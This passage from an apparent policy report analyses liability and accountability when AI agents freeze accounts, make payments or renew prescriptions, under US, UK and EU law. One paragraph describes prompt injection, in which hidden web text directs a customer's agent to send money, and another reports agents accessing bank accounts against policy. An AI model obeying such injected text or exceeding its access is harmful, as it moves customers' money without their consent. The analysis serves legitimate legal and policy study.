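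The weak point is the right to appeal a refusal of advance approval. The provider gets an explanation and can resubmit the request as often as it likes. But the refusal is not a formal decision on a claim, so the ordinary right of appeal begins only after the provider has delivered the treatment and Medicare has declined to pay. A patient who can't risk the bill may go without the treatment and so never be able to appeal.

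### A frozen account

The agent in case A freezes the building firm's account on a Friday afternoon, and the owner asks why. ECOA doesn't require the bank to explain, because freezing a deposit account is not a refusal of credit. The owner can complain to the bank or a regulator, but no US law gives customers a general right to a reason, an appeal or a human decision when a bank freezes their account.

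Customers whose accounts are frozen have some protection against unfair practices. In December 2022 the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts over several years because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as potentially fraudulent. Customers lost access to all the money in those accounts for an average of at least two weeks. The bureau treated the freezes as unlawful because the bank could have protected itself in less harmful ways. Such a finding comes years too late to help a customer who needed the money to pay wages.

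EU payment law goes further and normally requires a bank that refuses a payment order to notify the customer, give its reasons if possible and explain how to correct a factual mistake, unless another law forbids disclosure. Article 22 of the GDPR might also entitle a customer to human intervention. Because the GDPR protects only people, this would cover a self-employed builder but not the builder's limited company.

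Banks have two good arguments for withholding reasons. A thief who learns that the agent reacts to new devices and round sums will use an old device and send an uneven amount, such as $8,970. The law may also forbid the bank to explain its decision if it suspects money laundering. A US bank that files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury must not tell anyone involved about the report. In the UK, an employee who tips off a suspect can go to prison. When a UK bank asks the National Crime Agency for consent to make a payment, the agency has seven working days to answer, and if it refuses, the bank must usually wait another 31 days. During that time, the customer may hear only that the bank is reviewing the account.

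The strength of these arguments depends on whom the bank suspects. In case A, the customer is more likely to be the victim of the $9,000 transfer than the culprit, so calling them on a number the bank already had and telling them what looked wrong is the quickest way to stop a theft or clear up a mistake. If the bank suspects the customer, it has to be more careful. US law makes the report confidential, but it does not forbid every mention of the underlying transaction. A bank can usually ask for an invoice without revealing whether it has filed a report. An agent that talks to customers must not have access to such reports, because it might disclose one when a customer presses it.

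An appeal is much less useful to a customer who isn't told why their account was frozen, because they have to guess which documents would help. But an analyst who can see the whole file can reconsider the freeze and still keep the grounds confidential. So when a bank can't explain a freeze, it has all the more reason to guarantee a quick review by someone who did not set up the AI agent and has the power to overrule it.

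That analyst also has more options than the agent, which has only two. If the law allows the bank to make any payments, the analyst could hold the $9,000 and release the wages to the eleven workers the firm has paid every Friday for three years.

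## Who pays for a wrong payment or a wrong treatment

A quick review can release the building firm's money, but somebody still has to bear the losses from the weekend. Under US law, liability for a payment depends mostly on who ordered it, while liability for a medical injury depends mostly on whose carelessness caused it. Both are harder to determine when software gave the order or made the medical decision.

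### A thief in a personal account

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 protects people whose money leaves a personal account electronically without their permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation E. A transfer is *unauthorised* if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

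Suppose a thief steals a customer's password and orders the $9,000 transfer in case A, and the bank's agent releases it. The customer owes at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of discovering it. After that, the cap rises to $500, and it disappears for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first loss. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives worked examples in which the customer owes more than $50 only for transfers that a prompt report would have stopped. A customer who loses all $9,000 on the first day therefore owes $50 even if they report it a week late, and the bank bears the other $8,950.

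The bank cannot shift more of the loss to a customer by showing that they were careless, for instance that they wrote their PIN on the card. In court, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, regardless of whether its agent judged the transfer sensibly.

The result changes if the thief persuades the customer to send the money. Regulation E treats that transfer as authorised because the customer started it, even if the agent missed obvious signs of a scam. If a US bank tuned its agent only to reduce the bank's own losses, the agent would therefore look harder for stolen passwords than for scams. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to refund victims of such scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

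The bank's agent might also send $9,000 that nobody ordered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* list an "incorrect" transfer as a kind of error, separate from an unauthorised transfer. This one is not unauthorised, because that definition leaves out transfers that the bank or its employee starts. The bank must investigate promptly and correct the error within one business day of confirming it, and the customer doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the agent.

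### A payment by the customer's own agent

Customers can also give their own AI agents access to their bank accounts, and an agent told to book a flight for under $400 might book one for $1,900. Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The official commentary applies this rule to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the customer allowed, and the customer is liable for the full amount.

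Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled". But Lande, another lawyer, warns in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) concluded from a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates that the application of existing rules to agent payments is uncertain.

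One source of doubt is the word "person", which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits to human beings and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. The bank can reply that the company running the agent is an organisation or, if the customer runs the software on her own laptop, that nobody else is involved and she made the payment herself. Either reply leaves her with the $1,900 bill, so Goodwin is probably right about simple overspending.

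Who pays is less clear when a thief manipulates the agent. A thief can hide text in a web page that tells any agent reading it to send money, a technique called *prompt injection*. The bank would argue that the payment came from an agent the customer had authorised, while the customer would argue that the thief made the payment, using her agent as a tool. She has the better case, because the bureau's FAQs treat a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and pays from its mobile wallet. But the FAQs don't mention AI agents, and most of the entries on fraud date from 2021.

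Paying by credit card protects the customer only partly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use as $50, but a purchase by an agent that the cardholder set up may well count as authorised. The cardholder can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed, but this right is little help if the agent bought exactly what the seller advertised.

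The purchase may also bind the customer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can make a contract for its user even if no one reviews it. The act lets individuals escape some mistakes if they had no chance to correct them. Its drafters wrote that exception mainly for people who make errors while using someone else's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, so it is poorly suited to mistakes made by the customer's own agent.

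Disputes also depend on evidence that the bank may not have. At a November conference, reported in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), panelists discussed how a bank might see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to supply that record. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the protocol requires one digitally signed mandate for the shopper's instructions and another for the contents of the cart. A signed limit of $400 would show that the $1,900 flight broke the instructions, but it would not by itself require the bank to pay.

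Card networks have begun to write rules too. Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 put duties on the platforms that run agents but create no separate dispute process, according to Chargeflow, a company that sells dispute services to merchants. The European Commission's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would give consumers settings to control agents that make contracts for them. The European Parliament and the Council must still approve it.

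### What banks put in their terms

Some banks are trying to settle these questions by contract. Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a customer's third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and may block such tools (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the clause as deeming an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

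Before Wells Fargo added the AI clause, the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for whatever a person they had appointed did with the account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". That version made an exception where the law forbids this, as EFTA often does for personal accounts. The act voids any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it, so a bank cannot use a contract to classify a theft as an authorised payment.

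The clause that counts everything an agent does as the customer's own act would change little for the $1,900 flight, which she probably has to pay for anyway. It could matter more after a prompt injection, because a customer who reads it may never file a claim, even one she would win.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks have been restricting outside agents after detecting some that accessed accounts or tried to make transactions against bank policy. Lawyers interviewed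 for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

### Business accounts

The building firm has none of these protections, because EFTA covers only personal accounts. Its electronic payments mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Under Article 4A, who pays depends mainly on whether the bank and the firm agreed on a *security procedure*, such as a password plus a code sent to the owner's phone.

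If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm generally bears the loss even when a thief sent the order. The firm can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through the firm's own staff or systems. If a thief took the password from the bookkeeper's laptop, the firm could therefore lose all $9,000, while the bookkeeper would lose only $50 in a similar theft from a personal account.

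Whether a bank acted on automated warnings can decide such a case. In 2009, thieves sent about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine, and its bank recovered $243,000. The bank's software had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. A bank that installs the agent in case A and then ignores its alerts would be in a similar position.

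Article 4A gives little protection to a firm whose payments the bank wrongly blocks. A bank usually owes compensation for knock-on losses, such as penalties for late wages, only if it agreed to this in writing. Consumers have more protection in principle, because EFTA makes a bank liable for damage caused by failing to make a properly ordered transfer. But that duty is subject to the terms of the account, which commonly let the bank hold suspicious payments.

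| What went wrong | Who bears the loss: personal account | Who bears the loss: business account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password | The bank, apart from the customer's capped share | Often the firm, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure |
| A thief tricked the customer into paying | The customer | The firm |
| The bank's agent sent money nobody ordered | The bank | The bank |
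| The customer's agent overspent | Probably the customer | Probably the firm |
| The bank's agent blocked an honest payment | Depends on the account terms | Usually the firm |

### Where medical liability looks for a person

An injured patient usually sues for *malpractice*, which is negligence by a professional. The patient must prove that a clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the *standard of care*, and injured them as a result. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done, and the patient normally needs an expert witness to establish it.

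A hospital must also pay for the negligence of its employees at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. This *vicarious liability* helps patients because hospitals have more money than nurses. But it covers only employees' negligence, and software is not an employee. A patient harmed by software therefore has to show that an employee was negligent or that the hospital itself was, for instance in choosing the software.

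*Product liability* concerns the product instead. A maker can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a danger. In many states, a patient who claims that a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. US courts have often refused to treat software as a product, but that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed.

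For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the maker must warn the doctor, known in law as a *learned intermediary*, who is supposed to weigh the risk and advise the patient. If software renews the prescription, a new warning may reach every physician in the state without anyone considering what it means for the patient. The American Law Institute's influential summary of product law would require the maker to warn patients directly when it has reason to know that no clinician can reduce the risk. Courts developed that exception partly for mass vaccination, where patients often did not see their own doctor.

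| Doctrine | The person it looks for | If software acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | A clinician who treated the patient carelessly | There may be no clinician's decision to judge |
| Vicarious liability | A negligent employee | The employer has no employee's fault to answer for |
| Duty to warn | A prescriber who receives the warning | The maker may have to warn the patient |
| Design defect | Nobody | The patient must show a defect, and that software is a product |

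### One injury, four arrangements

Suppose the blood-pressure tablet in case B is lisinopril. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, which becomes dangerous when the kidneys fail. A hospital test three weeks ago found high potassium, but the renewal system has no access to that hospital's records, and the patient doesn't mention the test. The system renews the drug for 90 days. The patient's heart rhythm becomes unstable, and they spend ten days in intensive care.

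| Arrangement | Likely defendants | The patient's hardest point |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each renewal | The doctor and their employer | A competent doctor would have asked for the test |
| A doctor reviews a 10% sample | The company, perhaps the doctor | Better review would have prevented this injury |
| The vendor operates alone | The vendor | The software was defective, or owed a doctor's standard of care |
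| A hospital configures the system | The hospital and the vendor | Whose choice let this renewal through |

If a doctor approved the renewal, the patient has an ordinary malpractice case. The doctor may argue that the software recommended renewal, but professionals are normally responsible for the orders they sign. A stronger defence is that doctors often renew lisinopril without a recent blood test. If an expert persuades the jury that this is acceptable practice, the patient loses even though a test would have prevented the injury.

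If the doctor reviewed only a 10% sample, they probably never saw this renewal. The patient generally has to show that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so a complaint about how well the doctor reviewed the sample will usually fail. A better argument is that the software had made the same mistake before. After seven similar errors, the chance that the sample included at least one is 52%, so a careful reviewer would probably have had a chance to notice the problem. The patient needs the company's records of its other patients to show this.

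A vendor operating alone has no doctor to share the blame. The patient can argue that a company doing a doctor's work owes a doctor's standard of care, or that the software should have required a recent potassium result. The company may reply, as Utah's AI office did about medical records, that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety, but a company that avoids the FDA gives up this defence.

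Suppose instead that the hospital bought the system and switched off its check for recent blood tests because the check sent too many patients to busy clinicians. The patient can identify people who made a decision and sue the hospital for its own negligence. The hospital will say that the vendor should have made the check impossible to switch off, and the vendor will say that the hospital ignored its instructions. Many states keep the records of hospital quality committees out of court, which could hide why the hospital changed the setting.

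### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification can bring a product under the new rules.

Liability under the directive is *strict*, which means the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. If the renewal system came onto the EU market in 2027, the patient on lisinopril would have to show that the system was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

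The directive makes that easier than it would be in most US courts. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence once the patient has a plausible claim, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It also remains responsible for defects from its own updates, and the supplier of a defective language model inside the system can be liable.

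The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a customer in case A. It also does not replace national malpractice law, so a patient harmed by a hospital's misuse of sound software may still have to prove that the hospital was at fault.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A firm suing over a frozen account must therefore rely on its contract and on national law, which varies by country.

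### Insurance

A right to compensation is of little use to a patient if the start-up responsible cannot pay. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI and holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). The policy could close much of the gap left by having no clinician to hold liable, but only if the insurer accepts that standard when a patient makes a claim. The maker of the 2018 retinopathy device went further and accepted liability for the device's diagnostic errors.

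Insurers can price a physician's mistakes from decades of claims, but they have no comparable record for a renewal system. Doctronic told Nolan that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. At that rate, 30,000 renewals would produce 240 disagreements, most of them probably harmless. An insurer would need to know how many of the 240 could injure someone, and the agreement rate doesn't measure that.

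Repeated errors are a larger worry because the claims can exceed a policy's annual limit. US physicians commonly carry cover of $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. If one faulty rule injures twelve patients at $500,000 each, the claims total $6 million, and such a policy would pay only half. A company that runs one program for thousands of patients therefore needs a much higher annual limit than a single doctor, even if the program makes fewer mistakes per patient.

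Other policies may not fill the gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional general liability exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. A hospital whose insurer uses such an exclusion has to rely on its malpractice policy. If that policy covers only the services of licensed professionals, an autonomous renewal might fall outside both. A bank could have a similar problem with its insurance against employee theft and outside hacking, since a payment that an agent sends to the wrong account by mistake is neither.

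### Strict liability or negligence

Strict liability is attractive when software acts alone because the patient no longer has to identify a careless person, and because the cost falls on the company that has the records and can repair the system. Suppose an AI handles 100,000 renewals a year and ten patients suffer serious injuries costing $300,000 each. An extra check would cost $2 million a year and prevent four of the injuries, saving only $1.2 million. A court applying negligence might find it reasonable to skip the check, and the ten patients would get nothing. Under strict liability, the company would pay them $3 million, or $30 per renewal, which it could recover through its price.

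Strict liability would not make each renewal safer in this example, because the company still wouldn't buy the check. But it would make the price reflect the harm. Under negligence, the service looks $30 cheaper than it is, so patients and insurers may use it more than they should.

The best argument for a negligence rule is that human doctors already work under one. Suppose doctors handling the same 100,000 renewals would injure 20 patients and be negligent in four of those cases. They would pay $1.2 million, or $12 per renewal. Damages for an AI that injured half as many patients would be $30 per renewal, because strict liability covers every injury. Applying strict liability only to AI could therefore keep patients with doctors even when the AI is safer. Strict liability also wouldn't end disputes about causation, because people with chronic illnesses sometimes get worse on the right drug.

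For payments, the comparison favours strict liability. A bank can usually establish afterwards whether the customer ordered a transfer, and EFTA has long required banks to pay for most thefts regardless of fault. The CBA, which represents the banks that pay, credits that framework with giving consumers the confidence to move much of their spending to electronic payments. Extending the framework to cover prompt injection would be a small step, and would give banks a reason to build better checks on outside agents. But banks should not have to pay for every purchase that a customer's agent gets wrong, because they neither chose the agent nor saw its instructions.

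Liability for prescriptions could be divided in a similar way. A company could be strictly liable whenever its system breaks its own approved rules, such as by renewing a drug that is not on the list or doubling a dose. Those errors are easy to recognise, and a doctor who made them would usually be negligent too. If a renewal followed the rules, the patient would have to show that the rules were unreasonable, which is harder. The patient on lisinopril would be in this position because the system followed its rules, which did not require it to look for a potassium test.

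## Who answers inside the institution and along the supply chain

A company can pay for a loss without anyone explaining the mistake or fixing the system that made it. When the agent in case A wrongly freezes the building firm's account, someone should also be able to explain why and have the power to prevent it from happening again. One philosophical argument is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does.

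### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. With an ordinary product, the instructions divide responsibility between user and maker. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns can depart from anything its maker specified. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings.

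His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Nobody who makes or operates a learning machine has that control over its particular acts.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those acts, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, so the gap will widen.

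The premise about control is too narrow if it requires people to foresee each outcome. A head of fraud may let an agent freeze accounts knowing that about 50 freezes a day will be wrong. They can explain that choice even though they can't predict which customers will suffer. Matthias anticipates this reply and objects that a statistic about performance is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". He is right that the statistic doesn't mean anyone chose a particular freeze. But customers can also complain about the policy, which a person did choose.

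The claim that nobody has control only partly fits today's agents. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning as they work, whereas the language model in an agent usually stays fixed until a company updates it. The agent's actions are still hard to predict because its inputs vary so much. But the bank can decide which actions the agent can take, for instance by letting it hold a payment but not lock the whole account.

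In a footnote, Matthias dismisses having an expert check the machine's work. He argues that such machines exist for places without experts, such as a rural clinic with no pathologist to diagnose lung cancer. Most banks, however, have fraud analysts, and use agents partly because analysts are expensive. Matthias also counts supervision as impossible when the obstacle is economic, but when a bank decides that supervision is too expensive, whoever made that decision can be asked to defend it.

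Part of the argument still holds despite these replies. Even if a bank carefully tests, limits and monitors its agent, the agent may make a mistake that no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the bank still owes the customer an explanation and a correction. Matthias himself distinguishes being able to explain an action from being open to blame for it.

### Blaming the nearest person

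The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the opposite mistake, in which people blame someone who had little control over an automated system. She called this person's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because it protects the technology and its owners at the expense of the nearest human. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Much of the discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

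A bank analyst can end up in the same position. Suppose the agent recommends releasing $9,000 to a thief, and the analyst, who has three minutes per case, approves it. The log includes the analyst's name but not that of the manager who set the target of 160 cases a day. An investigator who starts from the log will probably conclude that the analyst was careless.

A nurse is often the last person who can stop a medication error. In 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee overrode the safeguards on an automated drug cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died, and in 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide. The hospital faced no criminal charge, although the nurse said staff routinely used overrides at the time because of problems with the hospital's systems.

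The cabinet was not AI, and some of the blame was fair because the nurse had also missed a warning on the vial. The case against a nurse would be weaker if an AI agent had ordered the dose, the order looked normal, and the nurse couldn't see the kidney result that made it dangerous. A fair investigation would establish what the nurse could see, how much time they had, and whether the hospital would have supported them if they had refused.

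An institution can make both mistakes about the same incident. Managers may say that nobody could have predicted the agent's action, then discipline the analyst for failing to predict it.

### Senior managers in the UK

The UK names responsible people in advance. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a response to the 2008 financial crisis, has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators must approve the people in a bank's top roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the senior manager in charge of that area, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

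This avoids most of the problem Matthias raised, because a manager can take reasonable steps to control an agent without foreseeing everything it does. Relying on a supplier is not necessarily a defence. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB adequately supervised the supplier responsible for the system.

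Several managers may be responsible for one agent. DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* explains that, at larger firms, the FCA places AI under the heads of operations and risk, while other senior managers are responsible for AI in their own areas. In case A, at least three people could therefore have to answer for the agent: the head of operations, the head of risk and the executive in charge of business accounts. This could lead to more scrutiny, or each of them could assume another has checked the agent.

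The FCA has consulted on whether to create a specific senior-manager responsibility for AI, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. The alternatives were to add AI to existing managers' statements of responsibilities or to give those managers more guidance. A single head of AI would be easy to identify, but might have no say over how the fraud department uses its agent. Naming an owner for each system would avoid this problem, as long as the owner can restrict the system or switch it off.

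The Treasury Committee called for clearer rules in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January. It wanted guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could cause harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), also from Regulation Tomorrow, reports that regulators replied in April by pointing to a 2024 FCA update on how the existing regime applies to AI.

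The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. Governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins notes that firms have struggled to apply the existing rules to new uses of AI, and expects supervisors to look more closely at those uses.

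Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports Rundle's view that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. On 23 November, five days after that article appeared, the FCA created a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), and announced it the next day. The page is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA reminded firms using agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

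That reminder makes clear who must answer to the regulator, but not how much they must do. The executive responsible for the agent in case A might get a monthly report on wrongful freezes and still not know whether the FCA would also expect a test of the off switch.

### Owners and off switches in US banks

US supervisors can fine or ban individual bankers after a failure, as the OCC did in 2023 with the former head of Wells Fargo's retail bank over its fake-accounts scandal. They don't generally approve a statement of each executive's responsibilities in advance. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommend identifying who is responsible for each main stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring. The guidance doesn't cover agents, and even a bank that voluntarily applied it to them could name a developer and a validator without naming anyone who can stop an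 agent outside working hours.

In June, examiners asked banks whether they could shut AI systems down and what they would do if one failed, according to PYMNTS. They also asked whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits. PYMNTS reports that the questions are meant only to help regulators understand how banks use AI. The questions also cover governance in general, though the report does not mention any about named owners.

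Switching an agent off is easier than covering its work. If the bank in case A gets 10,000 alerts a day and has kept ten analysts, they can review 1,600 at three minutes each. The bank then needs a rule for the other 8,400, such as releasing payments under $500 and holding the rest until the next day. Without such a rule, the agent's owner may hesitate to switch it off even when it is plainly malfunctioning. The owner also needs a deputy, since faults can occur outside office hours.

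### Hospital boards and accreditors

Medicare's conditions for hospitals make the governing body responsible for the hospital's services, including those provided by contractors. A board can't keep track of every piece of software in the hospital, so it has to delegate that work.

The Joint Commission, whose accreditation many US hospitals use to qualify for Medicare, published guidance on using AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to set up a formal structure for governing AI, involve people with the right expertise, and keep the board informed. It also advises them to assess tools for risk and bias, train staff, and keep monitoring the tools after they go into use. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

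It also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to outside organisations that collect such reports. Staff are more likely to report mistakes if the reports can't be used against them, and other hospitals can learn from what they report. But confidentiality can keep the information from the injured patient, so the hospital needs a separate way to tell the patient what happened.

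A committee can do little about software it doesn't know exists, such as the unapproved tools the Imprivata survey found, so a hospital has to find out what its departments are using before it can assign owners. For a renewal system like the one in case B, the owner should probably be a clinician with the authority to suspend it, supported by an engineer who knows how to do so.

### One frozen account, four parties

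Most institutions buy at least part of their AI, so the person who owns a system inside the institution may not be able to explain or repair it. Suppose the bank in case A gets its agent from a software vendor, which builds it on another company's language model. The model's developer then updates it, and the new version writes shorter summaries, which tend to leave out anything in a customer's payment history that is more than 90 days old.

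The building firm pays the same roofing contractor about every four months. When the firm sends the contractor $9,000 on Friday, the agent classifies the payee as new and freezes the account. An analyst reviews the freeze half an hour later, reads "no earlier payments to this payee" in the agent's summary and leaves the freeze in place.

| Party | Part in the error | Records it can see | What it can change | Whom it has a contract with |
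|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Changed how the model summarises | The text sent to the model, if it keeps it | The language model | The vendor |
| Software vendor | Did not test the update on infrequent payees | The agent's steps | The agent's instructions and tools | The developer and the bank |
| Bank | Let the agent freeze business accounts alone | The full payment history and the freeze | The agent's permissions and limits | The vendor and the customer |
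| Analyst | Trusted the summary | The summary, and the history if they open it | This freeze | The bank, as an employee |

The owner calls to say that the firm has used this contractor for three years. The bank can confirm this within a minute, so it knows the agent was wrong but not why. The vendor can see that the summary was incomplete, but may not know that the model changed. The developer knows about the update, but does not know that it led to a frozen account.

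To connect these facts, someone must have kept the exact records the agent sent to the model, the model's reply and the version number. Banks have good reason to ask developers to delete customers' data quickly, so the bank or the vendor should keep this record. The bank also needs a contractual right to see the vendor's part of the record within hours, because the building firm can't wait for lawyers to negotiate access.

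Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, because many people contribute to a harm and none of them controls the whole. It differs from the gap that Matthias described, since each party here controlled something. The developer could have announced the change, the vendor could have tested it, and the bank could have required a call to the customer before any freeze of a business account. The analyst could have opened the payment history, though three minutes may have been too little time to do so.

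Each party should answer for the part it could have changed, but the customer should not have to work out which part that was. The building firm has a contract only with the bank, so the bank should give the firm the whole explanation and then pursue the vendor. The vendor can then pursue the developer.

The same update may affect other banks. If 30 banks use the vendor's agent, each might see only a few strange freezes that night and treat them as isolated mistakes. Only the vendor is in a position to notice the pattern, so its contracts should require it to warn every client when one reports a fault. In October the FCA warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

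### What a bank should know about a vendor's model

SR 26-2 applies the same principles to models that banks buy as to models they build. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or method secret. They still advise the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outside experts validate the model, and keep checking its results. If the vendor customises the model, the bank should document and justify the changes.

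This advice works reasonably well for a fraud score that a vendor built from past payments. A bank applying it to an agent could not assess everything the language model learned from, but it could at least find out which model the vendor uses and test the complete agent on the bank's own cases.

The same three agencies issued separate guidance on third parties in June 2023, and it does apply to the agent because it covers any business arrangement between a bank and another company. It states that using a third party does not reduce the bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. It advises banks to investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate access to information, monitor the supplier's work and plan how to end the arrangement. It also advises them to consider the supplier's own subcontractors. PYMNTS reported that examiners were asking in June 2026 whether those subcontractors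 met the bank's standards.

The bank usually has no contract with the developer, which is the vendor's subcontractor. If the developer hasn't promised to notify the vendor of updates, the vendor can't promise the bank reliable notice. A very large bank may be able to insist that the vendor renegotiate, while a community bank will probably have to accept standard terms or do without the product.

Supervisors could oversee important suppliers directly. Federal law already lets US banking agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks, though it is less clear that this covers a developer that deals only with the vendor. In the UK, the Treasury can designate suppliers as critical third parties, which brings them under direct oversight. In January the Treasury Committee criticised the lack of progress in designating a major cloud and AI provider, according to Regulation Tomorrow.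 Direct oversight would mean that hundreds of banks don't have to send the same developer the same questions, but each bank would still have to test its own agent.

### A master file for foundation models

In its August discussion paper, the FDA suggested a voluntary file, which would be another way to get information from the developer of a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. The file would use the FDA's existing master file system, in which a supplier gives the agency confidential information about a component and device makers refer to it in their applications without seeing it.

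Innolitics lists what the agency would like such a file to contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- its known failures in health care, and test results for different groups of patients
- its safeguards
- commitments to give notice of updates
- whether logs are available for audit

A file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its finished product works, because the FDA evaluates the product as patients or clinicians will use it.

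For the renewal system in case B, a promise to announce updates could matter more than the architecture, because the maker could then test each new version before any patient used it. The audit logs would help if a patient was later harmed and the maker had to find out what the model had received and returned.

The main objection, which the FDA itself raises, is that developers gain little from disclosure. Medical devices are a small market for a company whose models have hundreds of millions of users. A written list of the model's known medical failures could also help an injured patient's lawyer if a court ordered the developer to produce it. Innolitics thinks disclosure could still become a selling point, since device makers would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. That is plausible if several developers offer models of similar quality, but a device maker that depends on one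 model has little leverage.

The FDA could strengthen the incentive by asking for less evidence from device makers whose developer had filed, or by expecting every maker to have a contract that guarantees notice of updates. Requiring such a contract would pressure developers without regulating them directly, but it could shut out small device makers that can't negotiate one.

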